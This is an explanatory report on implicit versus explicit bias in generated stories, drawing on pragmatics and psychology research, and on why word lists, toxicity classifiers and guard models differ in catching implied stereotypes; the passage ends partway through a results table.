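# Implicit and explicit bias in generated text, and why word-based filters miss implied stereotypes

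## What explicit and implicit bias in text are

A text can convey a stereotype about a group of people without stating it. *Uncovering Implicit Gender Bias in Narratives through Commonsense Inference* (Huang, Brahman and colleagues, 2021) contrasts the sentence "women can't park" with a scene in which a man guides a woman into a parking space although she has not asked for help. Nobody in the scene mentions women in general or calls the driver incompetent, but many readers will infer much the same generalisation. The paper also contrasts "women are weak", which states a claim outright, with "women cry", from which readers infer emotional weakness.

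Explicit bias in text is a negative or stereotyped claim about a group that the text states directly. Implicit bias is a claim about a group that the text doesn't state but leads readers to infer. The implied claim is that unstated generalisation written out as a sentence, which might be "women need help with parking" for the parking scene and "women are emotionally weak" for the second pair. Writing the claim out helps two people who disagree about a story see what they disagree about. For example, a reader who thinks the parking scene mocks the man for interfering would write a different sentence.

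Of the two implicit examples, the parking scene is more indirect. "Women cry" generalises about women and leaves only their supposed weakness unstated. The parking scene concerns one woman on one occasion, so the reader has to judge her driving and then extend that judgement to women in general.

*Understanding Abuse* (Waseem, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) made a similar distinction earlier, between explicit and implicit online abuse. It compared this to the linguists' distinction between denotation, a word's literal meaning, and connotation, its social associations. One of its examples of implicit abuse is the remark that "most of them" are "good at just mowing lawns", which contains no hostile word and depends on the reader knowing who "they" are.

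*Hidden behind the obvious* (2022), a study of social media posts, uses a competing definition based only on vocabulary. An abusive post is explicit if it contains slurs or profanity and implicit if it does not. "Women can't park" would then count as implicit, even though it states the stereotype openly. Keyword searches would also miss implicit abuse by definition, whereas a definition based on what the words state leaves the performance of word lists to be tested.

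### Three meanings of "implicit bias"

The terms "explicit bias" and "implicit bias" come from psychology, where they describe people. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, give the usual contrast between explicit bias, the attitudes and beliefs that a person consciously holds and can report, and implicit bias, automatic mental associations between social groups and other concepts. Psychologists measure these associations indirectly, most often by timing how fast people sort words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017) gives the example of Frank, who believes that women and men are equally suited to careers outside the home but may still associate women with the home. The implications of a story can differ from its writer's associations. Frank could write a story that doesn't imply a link between women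 and the home, and a writer without his associations could imply one by accident.

In work on language models, the programs behind chatbots, "implicit bias" has at least three meanings. One is a claim that a text implies, as in the parking scene.

Another kind of bias is associative bias, a model's tendency to link a group with a trait in indirect tests, regardless of how it answers direct questions. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) give a model a list of words such as "wedding" and "office" and ask it to write either "Julia" or "Ben" after each. A model that regularly writes "Julia" after words related to weddings shows an associative bias. The model's output is a list of word pairs, with no characters or events from which a reader could infer anything about Julia's life.

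The phrase also covers a model's reaction to a proxy cue, which is a name, dialect or habit that signals a group without naming it. Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitBBQ*, replace "Muslim" with "a person who prays five times a day", and "old man" with a person who has wrinkles. To test dialect as a cue, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, give models a remark about bad dreams that begins "I be so happy when I wake up" and ask them to judge the person who made it. They then repeat the question with the remark in standard English. The question never mentions race. In these cases the input is indirect, but the model's judgement may be blunt.

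This report is about the claims a text implies. Associative bias and proxy cues are relevant because they may cause such claims, and because papers often report all three under one name. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (Lin and Li, 2025), for instance, surveys word association, generated text and decision-making together as manifestations of implicit bias. Lin and Li may be right that a common tendency lies behind all of these, but a result about one does not apply to another without further evidence. A model could pair Julia with weddings in a list and still write a story in which Julia runs a shipping company. Vedula and colleagues distinguish their work from an earlier study by Huang and colleagues, which examined the attributes a model gives to women and men in its stories. Their own study tests whether attributes alone are enough to trigger a stereotyped judgement.

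The psychological vocabulary also causes some confusion, because in people "implicit" and "explicit" distinguish automatic attitudes from deliberate ones. Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, point out that for language models the distinction mostly refers to whether the questioning is indirect or direct, and that words such as "automatic" and "unconscious" are vague when applied to a model. Bai and colleagues likewise say that they borrow psychologists' measures without meaning to attribute human minds to models. This confusion doesn't affect the definition of implicit bias in text, which depends on the words and their readers and not on the inner workings of the writer.

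The word "bias" is imprecise on its own. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that they used the word for very different behaviours. Some papers used "racial bias" to mean that a system represented African American names as close in meaning to unpleasant words. Others meant that a program for detecting offensive language scored tweets written in African American English more harshly. The first concerns how a system represents a group, and the second how it treats authors.

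A single sentence can therefore be implicit in one respect and explicit in another. *Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) discusses the remark "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women", which names women directly rather than through a proxy cue but only implies that they are less qualified. The reverse occurs when a model reads that one of two people has wrinkles and answers that this person has trouble remembering things. The model states the judgement openly without naming the age group. Both the group and the judgement can also be implicit, as in an example about "someone of your background" from *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025).

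| | The words state the claim | The reader infers the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The text names the group | "Women can't park" | "We shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women" |
| A cue or hint signals the group | "The one with the wrinkles has trouble remembering things" | "Someone of your background must find this task challenging" |

A program that looks for the names of groups will miss the bottom row of the table, and one that looks for insulting descriptions will miss the right-hand column. Implied stereotypes in stories mostly belong in the top right-hand cell, because a story usually makes a character's gender clear through a name or pronoun but shows the character's supposed weakness through events.

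### Why a model has to invent, and what word lists do

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to process and generate text. It writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token from the text so far, p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁). It then takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The probabilities reflect patterns in the training text, including stereotypes.

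A request for a story leaves most of the story's details open. *Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Write a bedtime story for my daughter", which identifies the listener but not whether she prefers astronomy, looking after animals or distant worlds. When a test question leaves out necessary facts, a model can reply that the answer is unknown, an option included in the question sets that Vedula and colleagues use. But a story's hero has to do something, so the model fills in the missing details from its learned probabilities.

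Even grammar can force a model to choose how to refer to a character. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, ask models to continue a story in which a talking animal, such as a pig, says it must go to a river, a kitchen or some other place. The opening doesn't indicate the animal's gender, so to continue in English the model has to write "he", "she", "it" or "they", or keep repeating "the pig". A child listening may form a picture of the character from that choice.

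Many attempts to find bias in generated text begin with a lexicon, a list of words that researchers have assigned to a category. The categories can be insults, words about appearance, or broader aspects of portrayal. Muthukumarana and colleagues use dictionaries of agency (acting, deciding and leading) and communion (warmth, care and connection). Their program counts listed words, listed phrases, and words that begin with a listed stem. The resulting rates describe the vocabulary of the whole story, across all its characters.

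A lexical filter uses a list more bluntly, blocking or flagging a text because it contains listed words. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) mentions one widely used list, titled "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words". Huang and colleagues' two pairs contain no obscenities or slurs, so this kind of filter would miss even "women can't park". Adding "weak" to the list would catch "women are weak", but it would also flag "weak tea" and "weak signals". Adding "cry" would flag many children's books. There is no sensible word to add for the parking scene, since "guide", "car" and "space" are all harmless. For abuse, Waseem and colleagues likewise thought that dictionaries, used with some care, could help with the explicit kind, but that building a lexicon for the implicit kind might prove impractical.

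### Representational harm

The harm that stereotyped text can do is mainly representational, meaning that it demeans a group or narrows how the group is portrayed. Blodgett and colleagues distinguish this from allocational harm, in which a system unfairly distributes things such as credit or jobs. Of the papers they reviewed, 16% linked a representational harm such as stereotyping to a more distant allocational one when stating their motives, usually an imagined effect on how job applications are screened. Many of those papers used this effect to justify their focus even when they did not measure it. Blodgett and colleagues argue that representational harm needs no such justification, because language helps maintain the unequal standing of groups whether or not anyone can trace a lost job to a particular sentence.

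Such harm does not require an unkind tone. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) counts positive and neutral generalisations as stereotyping, along with hostile ones. Its examples include benevolent sexism, the attitude that women are delicate and need protection. The parking scene may therefore stereotype women even if the man is charming and the woman grateful. In their account, a stereotype presents the members of a group as like one another and unlike outsiders, and treats the shared trait as a mark of truly belonging to the group.

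Corvi and colleagues borrow their framework from speech act theory, a branch of the philosophy of language that separates the words of an utterance from its purpose and its effects. "Can you pass the salt?" is worded as a question about ability, but its purpose is to make a request, and its effect may be that someone passes the salt. Corvi and colleagues count representational harm among the effects, but they hold that an output which reproduces a harmful social hierarchy helps to entrench it as soon as it is generated, even before it changes anyone's beliefs. A critic could reply that a story cannot entrench a hierarchy if nobody reads it. This disagreement affects how harm is measured, because Corvi and colleagues could draw much of their evidence from the text itself, while the critic would want evidence about readers.

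Accuracy is a poor test for harmful portrayals when the claims are implied. "Women cry" is true, as is "men cry", and each event in a stereotyped story may be plausible. Engelmann and Susser (2026), in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, argue that accurate portrayals can help to keep harmful hierarchies in place, and that it is often unclear who has the authority to decide what portrayal of a group is accurate. They propose asking instead whether a portrayal diminishes people's ability to take part in society as equals. That question is harder to quantify, but it can be applied to a story with no false statements. They also explain that the problem has grown because one generative model can portray almost any group in any setting a user thinks of, whereas a credit-scoring system represents a person only as a borrower.

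Some of those settings involve children. Huang and colleagues listed education and work with children among the uses of automatic story generation, and Hofmann and colleagues note that teachers now use language models for lesson plans. Finkley and colleagues report that parents read their children stories from Google's Gemini Storybook, which produces ten-page illustrated books on request, and add that children's books shape early ideas about gender. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) makes the weaker claim that repeated exposure to stereotyped stories "may shape" how children see gender roles. The weaker claim fits the evidence better, since these studies examine the stories and not the children who hear them.

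Muthukumarana and colleagues propose a standard that can be applied without settling the size of the effect. When a request says nothing about a child's interests, changing the child's gender should not systematically restrict the abilities, activities and roles in the stories. The standard allows invention and personal details supplied by a parent. It also allows a single story about a girl who nurses a kitten, but a model would violate it by reserving such stories for daughters and writing about exploration for sons.

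## How readers infer a claim about a group from a story

A reader has to draw several conclusions in turn to get from the scene of unrequested help with parking to the claim that "women need help with parking". Each conclusion depends on background knowledge that the scene leaves out, and a further detail could cancel that conclusion.

| Conclusion | What the reader adds | A detail that would cancel it |
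|---|---|---|
| The man thinks she needs help | People usually help those who seem to need it | He is a parking attendant who guides in every car |
| She does need help | An onlooker can usually tell when a driver is struggling | She parks perfectly without looking at him |
| She parks badly in general | What people do reflects how able they are | The space is barely wider than the car |
| Women need help with parking | She is typical of women, and her gender explains the trouble | She passed her driving test that morning |

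The reader reasons from an effect back to its most likely cause. People often help a struggling driver, so a reader who learns of the help infers that the driver was struggling. This is usually sensible, but the man might be showing off, or worrying about his own car in the next space. A conclusion about her general driving ability is riskier. Chestnut and Markman (2018), in *"Girls Are as Good as Boys at Math" Implies That Boys Are Probably Better*, describe a tendency, at least in Western cultures, to explain other people's behaviour by their inner traits more than by their circumstances. A reader with this tendency will attribute the difficulty to the driver's ability even when the space was awkward.

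If the woman had asked for help, the reader could explain why the man is waving his arms without assuming that he has a low opinion of her driving, and so would learn little from the scene about what he expects of women. But her request would also strengthen the inference that she found the space difficult.

Readers have to infer the most when they generalise to women. Nothing in the scene shows that the driver has trouble because of her gender rather than her eyesight or her unfamiliar car. Readers who know the stereotype about women drivers can use it to explain her trouble, but without it they would have little reason to think about women in general. If a woman guides a man instead, readers can still conclude that this driver parks badly, but probably few will conclude that men can't park.

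An author can deny the claim because the text contains only the event, and the reader supplied everything in the middle column of the table. The author could add that the man is an attendant without contradicting the original scene, whereas someone who has written "women can't park" would contradict themselves by adding that women park well. The denial may be sincere, which affects how much blame the author deserves but not what readers are likely to infer.

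### What the wording adds

Linguists who study pragmatics, or how context affects meaning, distinguish several kinds of unstated content. Some depend almost entirely on the reader's reasoning, while others come from particular words or constructions, so a program can find them more easily.

The philosopher Paul Grice introduced the term "implicature" for what a speaker implies without saying it. *Pragmatics in the Era of Large Language Models* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Ann asks Bill, "Do you sell paste?" and he answers, "I sell rubber cement." Ann concludes that Bill doesn't sell paste, because she assumes he is cooperating, and if he had paste, the helpful answer would have been "yes". For Grice, cooperating means trying to be truthful, informative, relevant and clear. Ann's conclusion is a conversational implicature, which Bill can cancel by adding "and paste,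 too".

A reader can treat an author in the same way, asking why a story includes a man directing a car. Someone who saw this in the street need not ask why it happened in front of them. If the man and the driver later fall in love, the scene serves as their first meeting. If the story moves on to something else, the scene is more likely meant to show that the driver is incompetent. Grice's account assumes a speaker who means to imply something. A language model's story may have no such person behind it, but readers can still reason as if it did. A conversational implicature leaves no marker for a word list to detect, since neither "rubber cement" nor "parking space" signals that anything is missing.

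A conventional implicature, by contrast, comes from the fixed meaning of a word. Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026) took the title of their study of ageing in generated stories from a model's sentence, "Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change". The sentence states that Margaret was eager. "Despite" adds that her age made this surprising, which makes sense only if people of her age are usually less eager. The writer cannot easily withdraw this implication, because adding "as people of her age usually are" would make the sentence puzzling. A fact-checker who confirmed that Margaret was eager would still find nothing false in the original sentence. The writer's best defence is to attribute the surprise to a character in the story.

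A word list can catch the phrase "despite her age", which is a better entry than "despite" alone because that would also flag "despite the rain". But a model could still write "Margaret was seventy, but she was eager to make a change", which has the same implication and is marked only by the word "but".

A presupposition is an assumption that has to hold for a sentence to make sense. In Ma and colleagues' example, "The Queen of England is bald" presupposes that England has exactly one queen. "The Queen of England is not bald" presupposes the same thing, and linguists test for a presupposition by checking whether it survives negation. Suppose one story says that Julia "overcame the usual female fear of parking" and another says that she "never overcame the usual female fear of parking". Both sentences presuppose that women fear parking, even though they describe Julia differently. A search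 for group terms would find "female", but the presupposition depends on the word "the", which is useless in a word list.

Questions can contain presuppositions too. "Who looks after your children while you're at work?" assumes that someone has to stand in for this parent, and an interviewer who asks only mothers implies that childcare is a mother's job. In *Stereotypical Questions*, Beukeboom, Burgers and colleagues (2025) argue that biased questions may reinforce stereotypes because questions strongly influence where a conversation goes.

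A generic statement, such as "boys play with trucks", attributes a characteristic to a category without specifying how many members have it. Beukeboom and Burgers (2019), in *How Stereotypes Are Shared Through Language*, point out that one boy who doesn't play with trucks refutes "all boys play with trucks" but leaves the generic true. Because generics allow exceptions, stereotypes expressed as generics, such as "women can't park" and "women cry", are difficult to disprove.

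English has no special word to mark a sentence as generic. Only the article distinguishes "the cats have tails", which is about particular animals, from "cats have tails", which is about a kind of animal. "A girl wears pink" can also be generic, although it looks like a remark about one girl. Unlike a word list, a program that analyses grammar could search for plural group names without an article, followed by a verb in the present tense.

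### What readers take from a sentence

Word order alone can imply a difference between two groups. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, gives the example "Molly's cake is as good as Jessica's". A listener is likely to infer that Jessica's cake is the standard Molly is trying to match. Chestnut and Markman tested whether "girls do as well as boys at math" makes boys the standard in the same way, and so implies that boys have more natural talent.

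The first experiment had 640 participants, all adults in the United States, who were recruited online and divided into five groups of 128. Four groups read a short summary of real research that had found no gender difference in maths scores. The summaries differed only in how they worded the equality. The fifth group read no summary. Each participant then had to choose either girls or boys in answer to one question, which was either who is naturally more skilled at maths or who has to work harder to be good at it. A second experiment repeated the procedure with another 640 people for verbal ability, where the common stereotype favours girls. The percentages below are the shares who gave the stereotyped answer, crediting boys (for maths) or girls (for verbal ability) with more natural ability or less need for effort.

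| What participants read | Maths: favoured boys | Verbal ability: favoured girls |
|---|---|---|
| No summary | 67% | 80% |
| The stereotypically better gender as the standard ("girls do as well as boys at math") | 71% | 86% |
| The other gender as the standard ("boys do as well as girls at math") | 32% | 62% |
| Both genders together ("girls and boys do equally well at math") | 52–53% | 63–70% |

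"Girls do as well as boys" didn't measurably strengthen the stereotype, since the difference between 67% and 71% was not statistically significant. But it didn't weaken the stereotype either, even though participants had just read evidence against it. The clearest sign of an implied claim is that 68% of participants favoured girls after reading the reversed sentence, that boys do as well as girls at maths. Neither the research nor the common stereotype supports that conclusion.

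The wording did not reverse the stereotype about verbal ability, probably because people held it more firmly. Chestnut and Markman also asked participants how confident they were, and combined their choices and confidence into a score from −100 (certain that girls are better) to 100 (certain that boys are better). Without a summary, the average score was about 14 for maths and −39 for verbal ability. Implied claims may therefore influence readers most when they start with only a vague opinion.

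Swapping "girls" and "boys" in "girls do as well as boys at math" changes only the order of the words. A word-based measure that ignores order must therefore give both versions the same score, although they led readers to opposite conclusions.

Readers do not necessarily notice the difference. In a third experiment, Chestnut and Markman showed 384 adults a single sentence and asked whether it was biased against the gender it mentioned first, on a scale from −100 ("definitely not") to 100 ("definitely yes"). Sentences such as "girls do not do as well as boys at math" averaged 55. Sentences such as "girls do just as well as boys" averaged −44, so readers rated them as unbiased, though less strongly than "girls and boys do equally well", which averaged −71. People checking a text for bias may therefore approve a sentence that affects their answers to other questions.

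The result is limited because participants couldn't answer "neither". A reader with no opinion had to pick a side, and the wording may have influenced that choice without creating much of a belief. Chestnut and Markman also acknowledge that participants may have reported what they thought the author believed. A later student thesis by Doherty, *"Girls Are as Good as Boys" Implies Boys Are Better*, says in the rest of its title that the effect occurs only "in the Absence of Explicit Awareness".

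That restriction fits with other research on misleading language. Loftus and Palmer found in 1974 that witnesses of a car accident gave higher estimates of the cars' speed when the questioner said they "smashed into" each other instead of "hit" each other. According to Chestnut and Markman, people resist such wording better if someone warns them about it or if they read slowly and carefully. Listeners have to notice an implied claim before they can reject it, so writing the claim out may help.

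Researchers have tested the effect of generic statements using an invented group, which rules out existing stereotypes. Beukeboom and Burgers review work by Gelman, Ware and Kleinberg (2010) and by Rhodes, Leslie and Tworek (2012), who introduced preschool children and adults to the fictional "Zarpies" in a picture book. With the same pictures, some participants learned that "Zarpies hate ice cream" and others that "this Zarpie hates ice cream". Those who learned the characteristics from generic statements were more likely to expect them in Zarpies they had not met. They were also more likely to see the characteristics as inborn and permanent, a belief that psychologists call essentialism.

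Rhodes, Leslie and Tworek then tested whether essentialist beliefs in turn lead parents to use more generics. They told some parents that Zarpies were a distinct kind of people, with many biological and cultural differences from others, and gave them a wordless picture book to go through with their child. These parents used more generics than parents who believed that Zarpies were not a distinct kind. Together, the experiments suggest that parents could pass an essentialist belief to their children through the generics they tend to use, because children who hear generics tend to form the belief.

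People also describe behaviour differently depending on whether they expected it. Beukeboom and Burgers define linguistic bias as a systematic difference in wording that reflects such expectations about a group. *Seeing bias in irony* (Beukeboom and Burgers, 2020) summarises several forms that they and other researchers have found. Speakers tend to describe behaviour that fits a stereotype in abstract terms and behaviour that violates it in concrete terms. They might say that a woman who parks badly is "a nervous driver", but that a man who does the same "clipped the kerb". Speakers also explain unexpected behaviour more often ("she parked perfectly, having learned on a farm") and are more likely to describe it with a negation, such as "not stupid" instead of "smart". *The negation bias in stereotype maintenance* (2020) replicated the finding about negation in English, Dutch, Hungarian, Finnish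 and Serbian.

Hearers take abstract wording as a sign of someone's lasting character, and concrete, explained or negated wording as a sign of an exception. A story about a woman who parks well can support the stereotype that women park badly if it treats her success as surprising. Labels such as "female surgeon" work similarly, because they put the exception in a narrower category and leave the general idea of a surgeon unchanged. Beukeboom and Burgers note that most of this research used isolated, artificial sentences. A story may combine many such cues, and some may conflict.

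### From one character to a group

The parking scene contains no generic, so the reader has to generalise from one woman. The Zarpie experiments offer some evidence that people do this. Gelman, Ware and Kleinberg compared generics with sentences about an individual, some with the group name ("this Zarpie hates ice cream") and some without it ("this hates ice cream"). The sentences with the name led to stronger essentialist beliefs than those without it, though weaker ones than generics did. Naming the group therefore led to some generalisation even when the sentence was about an individual. By analogy, "he guided the woman into the space" might lead to more generalisation than "he guided Julia into the space". But participants knew nothing else about Zarpies, whereas readers of the parking scene know many women, including some who park well.

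Readers probably generalise more from a character who confirms a stereotype than from one who contradicts it. When someone contradicts a stereotype, people tend to place that person in a subtype and keep the stereotype, but they have no such reason to set aside someone who confirms it. Readers may therefore see a woman who parks badly as typical of women, and a woman who parks well as a "good woman driver".

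Even a reader who recognises the generalisation may reject it. Beukeboom and Burgers distinguished recognising a generalisation from accepting it in two experiments on irony. Participants imagined starting work at a company and hearing about a group of employees called "Ruysdaelers" or, in the second experiment, "Brinkers". Everyone received eight anecdotes about the group, four about good behaviour and four about bad. Some participants received only literal comments from colleagues, while others received ironic comments about either the good or the bad behaviour, such as "Gee, he is really smart" after something foolish.

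When colleagues were ironic about good behaviour and literal about bad behaviour, participants inferred that those colleagues had a negative view of the group, but didn't adopt that view themselves. This weakens the case that readers absorb whatever a text implies, although the experiments made the implied view unusually easy to resist. Participants all had four examples of good behaviour to weigh against it, and it belonged to identifiable people. In a story, the author invents the behaviour as well as the comments, and the narrator's opinions may not seem to belong to anyone in particular.

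Burgers, Beukeboom and colleagues (2015) gave neutral participants literal and ironic comments about players from two well-known rival football clubs. The comments affected both what participants thought of the commentator and their own attitudes to the clubs. Readers can therefore both recognise a stereotype and adopt it, but evidence that they did one does not prove that they did the other.

Repeated portrayals of individuals may have more influence than a single portrayal. Beukeboom and Burgers cite a study by Arendt and Northup (2015) of local television news in which African Americans were overrepresented as criminals. People who watched more of this news had more negative attitudes towards African Americans. Each news item concerned particular suspects, and no reporter had to make a claim about the group. But the finding is a correlation, and people with negative attitudes may also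 choose to watch more of this news.

Conversation can add to the effect. Thompson, Judd and Park (2000) had groups of three discuss their impressions of a category of people, then passed those impressions along a chain of other groups. By the end of the chain, participants attributed more stereotyped traits to the category and saw its members as more alike. A reader who dismisses one story may meet the same generalisation again when other people retell it.

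For AI-written text, the evidence is more indirect. Sojib and colleagues report a finding by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) that ageist statements may influence people's attitudes more strongly when they carry an AI label. If so, readers don't automatically discount a stereotype because a machine produced it. But these statements make the generalisation about older people explicit, whereas readers of a story have to infer it. Sojib and colleagues suggest future research on how readers of different ages interpret generated stories.

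Whether a single story is evidence of bias depends on what is being called biased. A single text can imply a stereotype, and the "despite her age" sentence implies one wherever it appears. The parking scene implies one only for readers who generalise from it, and some will reasonably see just one driver having a bad day. Sojib and colleagues similarly point out that older characters can accept help without losing control of their lives.

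A single story is weak evidence about whether the model that wrote it is biased. Suppose an unbiased model writes stories about someone helping a driver park and assigns both characters' genders at random, so a man helps a woman in 25% of them. A biased model writes that pairing in 60% of its stories, which makes it 0.60 / 0.25 = 2.4 times as likely to produce one. A reader who initially thought the two kinds of model equally likely should, after one such story, put the probability of bias at 2.4 / 3.4, or about 71%. If a man helps a woman in six out of ten independent stories, the biased model is 2.4⁶ × (0.40 / 0.75)⁴, or about 15, times as likely to have produced that set, and the probability of bias rises to about 94%.

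This calculation assumes that nobody picked the stories for their content. The even-handed model would still produce about 25 stories of a man helping a woman in every hundred, and a critic could quote any of them. If a reader knows only that the critic searched a hundred stories for an example, the quotation is hardly evidence, because either model would have produced one.

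## How word lists and toxicity filters work and what they lose

A publisher who wanted to keep stereotypes out of thousands of generated stories could not read them all, and would probably screen them with a program first. The simplest option is a lexical filter, which checks each text against a list of forbidden words, called a blocklist. One listed word is usually enough to block the whole text.

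Blocklists need very little computation, even for millions of web pages. Anyone can read the list and find the word that caused a text to fail, and an unchanged list gives the same answer years later. Blocklists also work well on the slurs they contain. A plain list misses altered spellings, but more elaborate tools can catch them. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit of the automatic moderator on the streaming site Twitch, disguised offensive terms in several ways. For certain frequent slurs, the moderator caught every version except the one spelled backwards, but implicit hate easily got past it.

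*Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) gives an idea of how much hatred can remain in extremist tweets after filtering. The researchers collected tweets from the accounts of American hate groups, then removed those that an existing program classed as offensive and any that contained a word from two lists of swear words and slurs. Human readers labelled about 19,000 of the remaining tweets, and judged 4,909 implicitly hateful and 933 explicitly hateful. Nearly a third therefore expressed hatred without using a listed word. The share would be far lower in ordinary text, which contains less hatred to begin with.

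Blocklists have also affected language models' training data. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a collection of English web pages that Google used to train its T5 model. C4's creators dropped every page that contained a word from the "Dirty, Naughty, Obscene" list, which was originally meant to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions. The blocklist removed about 8% of the pages (from 395 million to 365 million) but 21% of the text (from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion), so the removed pages were longer than average, probably because a longer text has more chances to include a listed word.

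Dodge and colleagues sorted a random sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. The largely sexual clusters held only 31% of the pages. Other clusters covered subjects such as medicine, science, law and politics.

### Lexicon counts and word embeddings

A lexicon count gives a rate instead of a yes or no. If a story has 500 words and 10 of them appear in a list of communion words, its communion score is 10 / 500, or 2%. Researchers can also restrict the count to words near the name of a group. Dodge and colleagues did this with C4, counting positive and negative words in paragraphs that mention "Jewish" or "Arab". Positive words made up 73.2% of these words for "Jewish" and 65.7% for "Arab". A question-answering model built from T5 showed a similar slant when they asked it questions such as whether an Arab woman or a Jewish woman was the bad driver.

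Counts like these can show that a collection tends to mention one group alongside more negative words, but not why. A sympathetic report about an Arab family whose house has burned down adds negative words to the total, just as an insult does. The gap between the two groups also varied by source, from 7.5 percentage points in C4 as a whole to 4.5 points in its New York Times articles and none in articles from Al Jazeera.

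A lexicon only matches the words in it, so a list with "weak" but not "frail" will miss a frail character. Word embeddings reduce this problem. An embedding represents each word as a vector, a long list of numbers, which a program learns from large amounts of text so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

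cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The result lies between −1 and 1, and a higher value means people use the two words in more similar contexts. A simple way to score a whole text is to average the vectors of all its words and compare the average with the vector for "weak". Describing a character as frail would now raise the score, but so might describing one as strong, since "strong" and "weak" appear in many of the same contexts.

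### The same words in a different order

"Tom guided Anna into the parking space" fits the stereotype about women drivers, and "Anna guided Tom into the parking space" reverses it. Both sentences contain the same seven words, once each.

The two sentences contain the same words the same number of times, so any score based only on word counts must be the same for both. This is true however the score is calculated from the counts, so a longer lexicon, better weights or a neural network trained on the counts would not help. Averaging the word vectors would not help either, because the average doesn't depend on word order.

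A program could in principle distinguish "he guided her" from "she guided him" by counting "he" and "him" separately, but a lexicon that puts both into one category of male words loses the distinction. Counting pairs of neighbouring words also helps in some cases, since only the first sentence about Tom and Anna contains "Tom guided". But "Anna was guided into the space by Tom" describes the same event and contains neither "Tom guided" nor "guided Anna". A program needs some way of working out the grammar to recognise that these wordings describe the same event.

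### Classifiers trained on examples

A classifier learns from examples instead of following a list. People label thousands of texts, for instance as toxic or not toxic, and a training procedure adjusts the classifier until its scores agree with most of the labels. The classifier then gives each new text a score, usually between 0 and 1. The user chooses a threshold and flags texts that score above it.

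A classifier's training labels determine what its score means. A sentiment classifier learns from texts labelled as positive or negative, so it measures how pleasant a text is. If the man in the parking scene is charming and the woman is grateful, the scene should get a positive score. A story about a woman who fights discrimination in an engineering firm may get a negative score.

Toxicity classifiers mostly measure rudeness. Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched the most influential one, Perspective API, in 2017, and it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied it. Jigsaw defined toxicity as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that would probably make people leave a discussion. The parking scene isn't rude, and a reader who disliked the story might not find a disrespectful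 sentence in it.

Several technical details made Perspective even less suitable for stories. It scored short passages without information about who was speaking or what came before. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it also read only the first 501 characters of each input, which its published documentation did not mention. A researcher who submitted a whole story would have received a score for roughly its first paragraph. The score did not measure severity or how many people would object. Jigsaw also sometimes retrained the model without announcing it. When researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. A word list avoids this problem because anyone can keep a copy of the old version.

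Unlike a word count, a modern classifier can take word order into account. ElSherief and colleagues tested how well several programs separated implicitly hateful tweets from harmless ones, using the F1 score, which penalises both missed hate and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. Perspective, which they did not retrain, scored 55.2. Classifiers trained on these tweets scored 60.6 with word embeddings, 64.4 with counts of words and short phrases, and 68.9 with BERT, a language model that takes word order into account. The best version of BERT reached 70.4. BERT had information about word order that the counts lacked, but it had also learned from much more text before this training, so the test does not isolate the effect of order.

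### Three kinds of lost information

A word-based measure of the parking scene misses who does what to whom, the everyday knowledge readers use to infer a trait from an event, and the comparison with how other groups are portrayed. Classifiers can recover these three kinds of information to very different degrees.

A classifier that processes words in order can identify who guided whom, and it depends less on how the event is worded than a program that counts pairs of words does. It still may not give the two sentences about Tom and Anna usefully different scores. If nobody labelled examples in which the difference mattered, nothing in training pushed the score to depend on it.

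Everyday knowledge, such as the assumption that people usually help those who seem to need it, is harder for a classifier to recover. ElSherief and colleagues examined 100 hateful tweets that their best classifier had missed. Understanding 11% of them required common sense about social norms, such as the idea that people who depend on others are inferior to those who provide for them. Another 19% relied on an unstated relation between parts of a sentence, as in "I like him and he's white", where "and" suggests that being white is a reason to like him. Connecting the classifier to two large databases of general knowledge did not improve its results.

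Larger language models have since become much better at this. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, compared a keyword lexicon and a toxicity classifier with three guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether a request or answer is safe. The test set contained hateful statements without slurs, profanity or explicit insults. It also contained harmless texts that resemble hate, such as those that mention a minority, quote hate in order to reject it, or use a reclaimed slur. These are the results for English:

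| System | Harmless texts flagged | Implicit hate missed | Ability to separate the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword lexicon | 52.7% | 60.7% | 0.43 |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41.3% | 15.0% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| PolyGuard | 60.7% | 0.7% | 0.87 |

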